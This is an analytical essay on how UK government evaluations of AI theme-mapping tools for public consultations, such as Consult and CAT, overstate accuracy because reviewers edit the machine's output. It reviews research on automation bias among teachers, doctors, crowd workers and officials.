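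The policy experts' feedback between the two phases may also have made the themes clearer. Clearer themes would make agreement easier for everyone, so some of Consult's lead over the reviewers may come from a better list of themes. Comparing Consult with each reviewer in the first phase, using the same responses and themes, could rule this out, but the evaluation's summary table does not include that comparison.

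### Two people editing the same answer

Even a comparison within one phase would favour the machine. Suppose Consult ticks only theme A, access for older and disabled people, on the pharmacist's response about Station Road. One reviewer ticks A and also theme C, because of the August traffic count. Another ticks A and also theme B, trade for local shops, because a pharmacy will lose business if its customers cannot reach it. Consult's F1 against each reviewer is 2/3. The reviewers ticked two themes each but share only one, so their F1 against each other is 1/2. Consult appears to agree with the reviewers better than they agree with each other, although it ticked fewer themes than either of them.

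The same thing happens across thousands of responses. Suppose each reviewer leaves the machine's ticks alone with probability *p*, the two decide independently, and they never make the same edit. Each matches the machine at rate *p*. They match each other only when both leave the ticks alone, which happens at rate *p*². With DWP's figure of 73%,

0.73² ≈ 0.53

So the machine would match each person 73% of the time, and the two people would match each other 53% of the time. These figures would be the same whether or not the machine's ticks were any good. If two people edited a junior colleague's rough draft in the same way, the draft would also match each of them more often than they matched each other.

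DWP's reviewers matched each other 65% of the time, well above the 53% the simple model predicts. Identical edits alone can't explain the gap. If the reviewers decided independently, both would edit the same response only 0.27² ≈ 7% of the time, so even if all those edits were identical, the match rate would reach only about 61%. The reviewers must have tended to edit the same responses, or edited less in the first phase than single reviewers did in the second. Either is plausible. Some responses are a single line with nothing to dispute, so both reviewers would leave those alone. And if each reviewer left 81% of responses unchanged in the first phase, the simple model gives about 65% without any shared edits.

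Both reviewers can have left the ticks alone on at most 65% of responses, because their answers would be identical whenever they both did so. If the 73% did hold in both phases, each reviewer must also have left the ticks alone on at least another 8% of responses, where the other changed them. So on at least 16% of responses, one reviewer saved marks that the other thought needed changing. The reviewer who saved them may have read the response carefully and agreed with Consult, or may have deferred to it.

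### A score that nearly doubled

DWP received a separate set of responses through a campaign on another organisation's website. One of the three questions asked what losing the Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for people's lives. The evaluation followed the same two phases. In the first, two reviewers edited Consult's ticks for 1,000 responses to each question. Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers' F1 against each other was about 0.48. In the second phase, with one reviewer and 500 responses per question, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86.

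Consult's mapping may really have improved. If policy experts reworked the campaign's themes, as they did those of the main consultation, the original list may have been vague or overlapping, which could explain why all three first-phase scores were so low. The reviewers may also have changed, or may have learned how Consult applied each theme and begun to do the same. They may have had easier responses to review, or made fewer edits. Each response had only one reviewer in the second phase, so nobody can check whether a second person would have made the same few edits. The Incubator for AI does not separate these possible causes, but it concludes that Consult "matches, and potentially surpasses" the usual agreement between people.

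The first phase gives little support for that conclusion. It is the only part of the DWP evaluation where the text reports all three comparisons on the same responses, and Consult scored slightly lower than the reviewers. Consult scores higher only if one compares its 0.86 from the second phase with the reviewers' 0.48 from the first.

The first-phase scores also show that reviewers who see a machine's answer do not always agree with it, since these two changed a great deal. Two people who edit the same text in unrelated ways should end up further from each other than from the original, but these two ended up slightly closer to each other. That suggests they made many of the same corrections, presumably because they both saw the same faults in Consult's mapping. This evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals for the three scores overlap.

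### CAT with and without a blind reader

The Department for Transport tested CAT's theme mapping both ways. In its blind test, people marked the themes without seeing CAT's output, and CAT's F1 was 0.75. In its live pilots, social researchers edited CAT's marks, and the F1 was 0.93. The difference looks like a direct measure of the reviewers' deference, but the two tests had little in common:

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
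|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Responses marked | 9,098 | 720 |
| Questions | Three on transport strategy and eight that researchers put to paid crowd workers | Six on booking driving tests and one from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine |
| Theme list | Written by people | Written by CAT, then edited by reviewers |
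| Marks used as the correct answer | Department researchers', or the majority view of three crowd workers | CAT's own marks, as edited by social researchers |

Several of these differences would raise the live score even if anchoring had no effect on reviewers. CAT should apply themes more accurately when it has worded them itself. The department also upgraded its models before the driving-test pilot, which it thinks improved the themes and which may have improved the mapping too. And the crowd workers' marks were probably less reliable than a social researcher's. On two of the strategy questions, where the department's own researchers did the marking, CAT scored 0.86 and 0.90 in the blind test. But the department used the blind datasets while developing CAT and may have unintentionally tuned the tool to them, which would make the blind score of 0.75 too high.

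The precision scores are the most revealing. In the blind test, about 29 in every 100 of CAT's marks were absent from the human version, but in the live pilots reviewers removed only about four in every 100. CAT may have made fewer doubtful marks in the pilots. The blind annotators may also have missed themes that were present, or the majority rule may have discarded themes that only one of them spotted. But deference could also explain the gap, if reviewers left arguable themes ticked that they would never have ticked themselves. Some reviewers did object that CAT could "read too much between the lines", so they were not accepting everything.

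The department acknowledges the risk of anchoring in its live results. It defends them by pointing out that the people who edited the marks, unlike the crowd workers, knew the policy area and the data. That is a good reason to trust the edits they made, but it doesn't show what they would have marked on a blank form.

People reviewing each other's work may produce the same effect. Two Department for Transport researchers independently marked 50 responses to one strategy question and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two other questions, one researcher marked all the responses and the other reviewed a tenth of them, with agreement of 0.99. The department doesn't specify which measure this is. If it is a kappa, the researchers agreed much more closely when one started from the other's answers. But it may be raw agreement, which was already 0.97 on the first question, so the difference may be small.

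Blind marks make it possible to compare a machine with people fairly. Suppose each person marks a theme wrongly with probability *e*, the machine does so with probability *m*, and nobody's errors depend on anyone else's. Two people then agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², and a person and the machine agree with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*) + *em*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

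(*e* − *m*)(1 − 2*e*)

If people are right more often than not, the machine agrees with them more often than they agree with each other exactly when it makes fewer errors than they do. This no longer holds when a reviewer edits the machine's answer, because the reviewer's errors then depend on the machine's.

CAT passes this test against crowd workers. On all eight of their questions, CAT's kappa with the individual workers was higher than the workers' kappa with each other, by at most 0.05. The scores were modest, between 0.37 and 0.56 for CAT. CAT did worse against the department's researchers. On the 50 responses they marked independently, their kappa with each other was 0.77, and CAT's kappa with them was only 0.60. On 50 responses to the Kharkiv survey, where a researcher edited CAT's marks, CAT's kappa was 0.92 and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.75. The department's summary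 is that CAT generally agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, or better. The blind evidence supports this for crowd workers but not for specialists, for whom the only blind comparison is the small sample of independently marked responses.

### The same texts with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues kept the texts, the labels and the model's output the same, so they could isolate the effect of seeing suggestions. They took 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination, along with 20 labels written by community workers. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the excerpt. Other workers also saw one of three displays:

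- a line of "suggested tags" from GPT-4
- the same line, with a note that the tags came from AI
- a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people took part and made more than 7,000 annotations.

The overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81 and 87% with them, depending on the display. It was still higher with suggestions when the researchers told workers that the tags came from AI. When the researchers counted a label only if all five workers had chosen it, the overlap rose from 8% in the control group to 38% with the highlighted form. This unanimity came partly from showing all five workers the same suggestion, although an institution would normally take it as a sign that its labels are reliable.

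Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's rose similarly, from 0.47 to 0.79. The increase varied by label. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for a label about community organisations providing health education, but stayed at 0.81 for one about life after the pandemic. GPT-4 may have used the health education label in a different sense from the control group, in which case the workers who saw its suggestions largely adopted that sense.

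Inattention does not explain the result. Workers who saw suggestions did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, and they took no less time. They also reported feeling more confident.

The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to four excerpts in the control group and 19 among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. The higher count may be closer to the truth, since someone working through a list of 20 labels will forget some of them and a suggestion can remind them. No expert ruled on the disputed excerpts, so the experiment cannot show how many of the new labels were improvements.

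The study's numbers also can't be applied to civil servants. The workers had no expertise in the subject, the task was deliberately ambiguous, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might be harder to sway. But suggestions alone produced an increase of 0.32, which is larger than the gap of 0.18 between CAT's two scores. To attribute a high non-blind score to the machine's accuracy, an evaluator needs evidence that the reviewers were much less suggestible than these workers.

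### The evaluators' reply

The teams behind Consult and CAT have two replies to this criticism. One is that theme mapping has no single correct answer, so no test could strictly measure accuracy. The Department for Transport calls the correct answer in this kind of work "slippery" and says that a perfect score is often out of reach. This is true, and a fair defence against reading 0.76 to mean that a quarter of the work is wrong. But it undermines the government's claim that Consult is as accurate as people. If there is no correct answer, an evaluation can show at most that the machine reads responses as an independent person would, and only blind marks can show that.

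A machine's disagreements with people may also distort totals more than people's disagreements with each other. If six reviewers each define a complaint about evidence differently, their differences partly cancel out in the total, but a single model that applies a narrow definition to every response makes the total too low. An F1 score does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

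The other answer is that the disagreements hardly affect the results. The Incubator for AI argues that policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about the exact count for each, and that reviewers' edits barely changed that ranking. In the DWP evaluation, themes moved half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places.

The Scottish figures are less reassuring. The evaluation illustrates its argument with the question that had the fewest themes:

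| Theme | Consult's count | Count after review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The same three themes stay at the top after review, but A and B swap places, so a report that used Consult's ranking would have listed the wrong theme first. Theme C stays third even though reviewers added it to 35 responses, about a quarter of its final total. In four of the other five questions, a theme moved four or five places.

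These rankings have the same weakness as the F1 scores. They compare Consult's order with an edited version of that order, so they cannot reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. In the New York experiment, basing decisions on data ranked a distant last among three personal motives for vaccination when workers had no help. With GPT-4's suggestions, it rose to joint second. An evaluator who had only the assisted labels would not have known that unassisted labelling produced a different order.

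CAT's blind test provides better evidence for the evaluators. It ranked themes by how often CAT marked them and compared this with the ranking from people who had not seen CAT's marks. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.86 over 11 questions. The lowest score, 0.51, came from a question where most themes were almost equally common, so small differences in the counts could change their order. This is somewhat reassuring for an official who wants to know the main concerns in a consultation, although it is evidence about CAT and not about Consult.

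Whether the machine has been tested on different groups of respondents also matters. DWP's evaluation found almost the same F1 for people who reported a disability (0.819) and people who did not (0.815), and concluded that Consult showed no bias. But both scores were calculated from ticks that reviewers had edited, so they would not reveal any misreading of disabled people's responses that reviewers also let through. The Department for Transport ran a similar check using blind marks, which is a stronger design, and found no systematic difference either. However, all its respondents came from an online platform for paid research participants, and so few were over 70 or had no qualifications that the check can't support conclusions about those groups.

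A stable ranking of themes doesn't show that rare points were caught. DWP's ranking test left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because small changes in a low count can move a theme many places. This is statistically sensible, but on a question with 4,000 responses it excludes any theme raised by fewer than 200 people. If Consult missed the pharmacist's remark about August and the reviewer left the tick box empty, the F1 score for that response would still be a perfect 1, and the order of the main themes would not change.

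## How often do reviewers let machine errors stand, and why?

Researchers can plant an error in the machine's output so that they know which answer a reviewer should change. This helps them tell deference from agreement, but a reviewer who misses the error might have made the same mistake alone. The most informative experiments therefore use errors that are easy to see, collect the reviewer's own answer before showing the machine's, or include a group that works without the machine's help.

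### Teachers with a wrong score in front of them

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error about as easy to see as possible. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject, with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI system had.

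The score was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh condition, where four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient condition, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. Each teacher saw one version and entered their own score. The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's score and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

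| Condition | Fair score | Score shown | Average gap when a colleague "gave" the score | Average gap when AI "gave" the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 5 | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Lenient | 2 | 5 | 1.930 | 1.813 |

In the harsh condition, the AI label widened the gap by 0.300 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, which is 22% of 1.384. Without this adjustment, the difference was 0.200 points, or 14%. In the lenient condition, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the confidence interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh condition. The label's effect did differ significantly between the two conditions when the researchers analysed them together.

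The teachers fell well short of the fair score whichever label they saw. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be 3 points below the fair score of 8. If every score in that condition lay between 5 and 8, the teachers moved on average 54% of the way to the fair score when they thought a colleague had set the 5, and 47% when they thought AI had. Most of the shortfall therefore has nothing to do with AI. Some of it may not be anchoring either, since some teachers may not have thought that each answer was worth exactly two points. A group that saw no score would have settled this, but the experiment didn't have one. The averages also don't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged.

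As a critique on the news site Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who tends to give high scores will land closer to 8 in the harsh condition and further from 2 in the lenient one. The larger gaps in the lenient condition are therefore not evidence that teachers defer more to generous scores.

After entering their score, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh condition to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility, meaning how far teachers saw the grader as accountable for its decisions. The shares total more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately and the two ratings overlap. They detected no contribution from the other three ratings. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in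 Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In the lenient condition, teachers rated the AI lower on all five qualities, which seemed to make them correct it more.

This explanation has a problem. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both conditions, though by less in the harsh one. The part of the label's effect that runs through perceived ability is a product:

effect of the AI label on perceived ability × effect of perceived ability on the gap

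If the AI label lowers perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers corrected a grader more when they thought it more able, which is the opposite of the explanation. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics might change the sign of the label's effect on perceived ability, but the researchers don't reconcile the two findings in their main text. Teachers also rated the grader after scoring, so a teacher who had just let a low score stand had a reason to rate it well. Random assignment supports the finding that the label mattered, but the explanation of why it mattered is much less certain.

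### Bad advice and missing warnings

Research on automation bias began with aviation. Skitka and colleagues published *Does automation bias decision-making?* in 1999. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a definition from this line of work, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot may rely on a warning light and stop checking the instruments.

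*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people make when they let machine errors stand. They make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In the Station Road case, a reviewer who accepts the machine's incorrect "support" label for the pharmacist's stance makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks the August traffic count because the machine left theme C unticked makes an error of omission.

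In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they concluded that complacency (the tendency to rely on automated advice) and the tendency to adopt that advice without independent checks both stem from how people divide their attention. On this view, deference depends partly on workload. A reviewer with a hundred responses to clear may focus on what the machine has highlighted and have little attention left for the rest.

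The Greek experiment tested only errors of commission, since every teacher could see a wrong score. Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In medicine, incorrect prompts from detection software have made readers miss cancers they had found unaided, according to the literature review in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

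Something similar could happen in peer review. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that reviewers may change what they investigate if they know in advance which issues an AI report will check, even if they submit their reviews before the report arrives. Leaving those issues to the AI is sensible if it checks them well, but if it doesn't, nobody has checked them properly.

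### The error matters more than the reviewer's diligence

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. How many errors the workers caught depended heavily on the type:

| Planted error | Caught | Left standing |
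|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 18% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% | about 23% |
| Breach of the rules for what counts as a valid figure | 31% | 69% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so the workers had what they needed to catch even the last kind. But the 69% is probably not all deference to the AI. One table held a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled it correctly, so most rejected a correct answer. Anyone who simply trusted the AI would have got that table right, so these workers were trying to judge the figures but lacked the knowledge to do it.

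A wrong stance label is like a wrong digit because the reviewer can check it against the text. Deciding whether the pharmacist's August point needs a reply is more like applying the accounting rules. The results suggest that reviewers will catch wrong labels far more often than wrong decisions about replies, so a high catch rate for labels would be a poor guide to how well they review overall.

Other researchers recorded each person's answer before showing the machine's, so they could directly identify overridden judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, the expert's estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong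 one in 38.

The researchers therefore give a rate of about 7% for automation bias, or 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

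The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US Army cadets at West Point with members of the public on an identification task, also recorded participants' first answers. Members of the public abandoned their first answer for wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

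A department that worries only about reviewers deferring to the machine could therefore make them less accurate. If they already ignore good suggestions, a stern warning about the machine will cause more labelling errors than it prevents.

### Officials, analysts and judges

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people who make public decisions follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They found no general automation bias in any of three experiments. In an experiment with 904 citizens, they found selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Human-AI Coevolution, a catalogue of research, summarises the result as biased adherence and not automation bias.

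The experiments found selective adherence among citizens, but it did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the civil servants shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The scandal may have made officials unusually alert. The OECD still lists selective adherence and automation bias as possible risks for civil servants that need more research.

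If reviewers of consultation responses behaved this way, an average correction rate would hide it. Suppose a machine scores two equally good responses too low, one in polished English and one with spelling mistakes. A reviewer who raises only the first score has corrected half the errors but left respondents who make spelling mistakes at a disadvantage.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied a task closer to a consultation team's work. They asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without AI help. The other two first received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had already labelled. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12.

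About half of the difference between the pairs' final topic counts comes from how they combined their lists. The unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and kept all 27 distinct ones. The aided experts found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, and merged the 20 distinct topics into 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics rather than adding new ones. Because each condition had only two experts, some of the difference may also come from the individuals themselves.

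The topics missing from the model's list are better evidence. All four experts agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which the model's list had not covered in any form. One of the five, policing and surveillance, took up only about 6% of the text, but the experts fought to keep it. They could because two of them had read the interviews without the model's list. By contrast, when a policy team signs off Consult's themes, everyone may start from the machine's version.

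In a further stage, each expert assigned topics to one new transcript without help and to another with the model's suggestions. Average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and reading speed more than doubled. One expert's agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, even though that expert worked almost four times as fast with the suggestions. These individual changes are rough estimates because each expert read different transcripts in the two conditions, but they suggest that reviewers can save time with a machine without adopting its answers. The study included no planted errors, so, like the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, it cannot show which of the changed labels were mistakes.

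Some reviewers of written opinions have resisted a model's mistakes. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled the stance of tweets after seeing a model's suggestions. They changed 101 suggestions of "support" to neutral or unrelated, and 88 suggestions of a neutral comment to support or opposition. The researchers concluded that the students were not very susceptible to the model's errors, which fits the results from the emissions tables.

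In the largest field experiment so far, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training only, or general training alone. Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, while appeals fell slightly and the quality of written judgments did not decline. These results favour the tool, but they don't show how often judges accepted its errors, because the researchers planted none and a judge who accepts a mistaken summary may still write a judgment that nobody appeals.

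Nobody appears to have run a planted-error experiment on civil servants reading consultation responses, though it would be cheap. A department could remove some correct ticks, add some wrong ones, and count how many of these errors its reviewers fix.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed several causes of deference. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) treats technical, psychological, social and normative factors as interacting, but the causes are still worth separating because each would lead reviewers to behave differently.

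| Proposed cause | Reviewers should defer more when | It should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | They see an answer before forming their own | Whether a person or a machine gave the answer |
| Saved effort | A correction takes more work | How expert the source seems |
| Perceived competence | They believe the source is usually right | How much work a correction takes |
| Fluent explanations | A well-written reason comes with the answer | Whether the reason is sound |
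| Fear of blame | They would have to defend overruling the machine | What they privately think of the answer |

Anchoring is consistent with the large gaps that the Greek teachers left under both labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that also fits this explanation. Humans wrote all the medical advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. Anchoring also occurs without machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies of it among judges. But anchoring alone cannot explain why the AI label widened the gap in the harsh condition, since both groups of teachers saw the same 5.

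Beck and colleagues directly tested whether reviewers let errors stand to save effort. Half of their workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The extra work made these workers less likely to reject figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

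A small cash bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, which suggests that laziness was not the main problem, although only the top tenth could win the bonus. Saving effort doesn't explain the teachers' behaviour either, because giving an 8 instead of a 5 takes no more effort when the 5 came from a machine.

The best evidence that reviewers let errors stand because they think the machine is competent comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). Participants read game show transcripts and judged who was lying. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how poor it was, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed the adviser's accuracy. Anchoring would not predict this recovery, since the participants still saw the advice.

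But Beck and colleagues gave some workers three wrong figures in a row at the start, and these workers trusted the later figures as much as everyone else did. People may need to be told about a tool's record because they don't work it out from its mistakes, especially if they don't notice them.

Fluent explanations raise a tool's credibility, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, and language models produce them with every answer. Experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* show that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In theme mapping, how easy it is to check depends on the error. If Consult ticks theme A and its reason points to the pharmacist's older customers, a reviewer can check the tick in seconds, but if Consult leaves theme C unticked, there may be no passage to check.

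The teachers in Greece deferred to the AI even though it gave no explanation, so deference does not depend on a fluent one. In a separate registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), Goulas and colleagues planned to divide about 1,500 teachers into three groups, which would see the AI's score with a short reason, the score alone, or no score. The third group would also show how teachers score work without an AI score to anchor them. The registry entry lists no results.

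Fear of blame is the explanation with the least evidence. It cannot easily explain the Greek result, because the survey was anonymous and no student received the score. The closest evidence is the link with perceived responsibility, which suggests that people may correct less when they think the machine is responsible for the decision. In an office, fear of blame could discourage corrections, because a reviewer who wrongly overrules the machine has nobody else to blame, or encourage them, because a reviewer who approves an obvious error may have to explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

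No single cause explains all of these findings, but anchoring and perceived competence together account for most of the experimental results. They call for different responses. Telling reviewers how accurate a tool is might correct a mistaken belief about its competence, but reviewers would still see the tool's answer first and could still anchor on it.

### Expertise, training and labels

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias somewhat. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of this bias was much weaker when specialists did a task from their own work than when crowd workers did a task in which they had no stake. Results from online workers may therefore not apply to officials.

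Still, the Greek teachers were specialists working in their own field, and so were the radiologists in an experiment where wrong AI advice badly hurt the performance of even the most experienced. DHInsights, a health technology outlet, reported that doctors were also no better than lay people at noticing that an AI system had misclassified patients.

In the harsh condition, the AI label clearly affected teachers who had postgraduate degrees, were under 51, specialised in the humanities or were confident with technology. It had little or no effect on the others. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences may be partly noise, but there is no sign that more education or technical confidence made teachers less susceptible to the label.

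General training in AI has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious planted errors. The first group scored 84.9% and the second scored about 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter writer Patel.

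The 14-point difference overstates the harm from bad advice if the error-free suggestions helped the first group. Every doctor had 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that this was not enough to prevent the harm, but it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

More specific information may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. These doctors scored significantly higher. They saw both together, so it is unclear which helped, and they may simply have used the ratings to identify which answers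 to doubt.

In these experiments, labelling an answer as AI-generated did not protect reviewers against its errors. Crowd workers who knew that their suggested tags came from AI still moved towards them. The source made no difference in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues or by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, and in Greece the label made the problem worse for harsh scores. The Greek teachers were, on average, reluctant to let AI grade students, rating their willingness at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

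In the emissions experiment, by contrast, people with a low opinion of AI caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. It helped that four of the seven figures that counted towards their accuracy were wrong. If a tool instead got 90 marks in 100 right, a sceptical reviewer who caught two more of the ten errors would still end up less accurate if they wrongly changed just three of the 90 correct marks.

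## Where does human judgement improve the result?

Review improves the result only when the reviewer fixes more wrong outputs than they spoil correct ones. Let *m* be the share of outputs the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. Then

error after review = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs, and give them 1,000 outputs from each of two machines:

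| | Machine wrong 20% of the time | Machine wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 20 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 40 | 47.5 |
| Errors after review | 160 (16%) | 77.5 (7.75%) |

The same reviewer improves the first machine's work and damages the second's, because the better machine leaves fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. The reviewer breaks even when the machine's error rate is

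*m* = *s* / (*s* + *c*) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 11%

An institution that upgrades its model and leaves the review process alone can cross that line without anyone noticing.

The reviewer can still be useful with the better machine if some errors matter more than others. They correct 20 errors and spoil 47.5 outputs, so review is worthwhile if each correction does at least 2.4 times as much good as each spoiled output does harm. That is plausible if the corrections restore missed objections and the spoiled outputs only gain an unnecessary tick.

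Sending the reviewer only the outputs the machine is most likely to get wrong also helps. Suppose 30 of the better machine's 50 errors fall in one group of 100 outputs. If the reviewer checks only that group, they correct 12 errors and spoil 3.5 outputs, which leaves 41.5 errors in total, compared with 50 under no review and 77.5 under full review. Whether human review improves the result therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong and whether people can recognise its errors.

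### Missing themes and wrong marks

Human judgement improves the list of themes. In its blind test of CAT, the Department for Transport compared the tool's themes with lists that people had written independently for 11 questions. CAT found about 124 of the 165 human themes, or 75%, and the share ranged from 57% to 85% by question. In the live pilots, where reviewers started from CAT's list, that list contained 90% of the themes in the final version.

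People and CAT sometimes divided the same material into themes of different sizes, and a language model decided which themes matched. The missing quarter in the first figure therefore isn't necessarily what CAT failed to find or what reviewers add. The department also says that with human review the chance of finding every main theme approaches 100%. But it treats the reviewed list as the correct one, so a theme that both CAT and the reviewer missed doesn't count against them. A better test would compare the reviewed list with one that other people had written blind.

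The closest thing to that test is the department's call for ideas on a national transport strategy, which both evaluations include. On three of its questions, CAT found 64%, 78% and 82% of the themes that people had listed without seeing CAT's themes. Across 19 questions in the live pilot, CAT's list included 84% of the final themes. The two evaluations differ more on precision. Between a third and almost half of CAT's themes had no counterpart in the blind lists, but reviewers who started from CAT's list kept 89% of its themes unchanged.

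Some of those extra themes were probably real points that the human analysts had missed, in which case CAT improved their work, but others may have been trivial or invented. The department did not separate the two, so nobody knows how many themes a careful reviewer should have removed.

The results also varied between the live exercises:

| Exercise | Final main themes already on CAT's list | CAT's main themes kept unchanged |
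|---|---|---|
| Survey of Kharkiv residents | 77% | 100% |
| National transport strategy | 84% | 89% |
| Driving-test booking | 100% | 90% |
| Net zero ports | 100% | 97% |

The last two lists came after the department's model upgrades, which probably explains the better results. Reviewers still had editing to do on those lists, but they added no main themes. For the ports exercise, this is fairly good evidence that the list was complete, since the reviewers read every response. The evidence is weaker for the driving-test questions, which drew about 25,600 responses each, because reviewers read only a sample.

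Reviewers split themes that contained two ideas and merged themes that overlapped or repeated each other. They also added points CAT had missed, rewrote titles for clarity or emphasis, and dropped themes they considered irrelevant or too specific.

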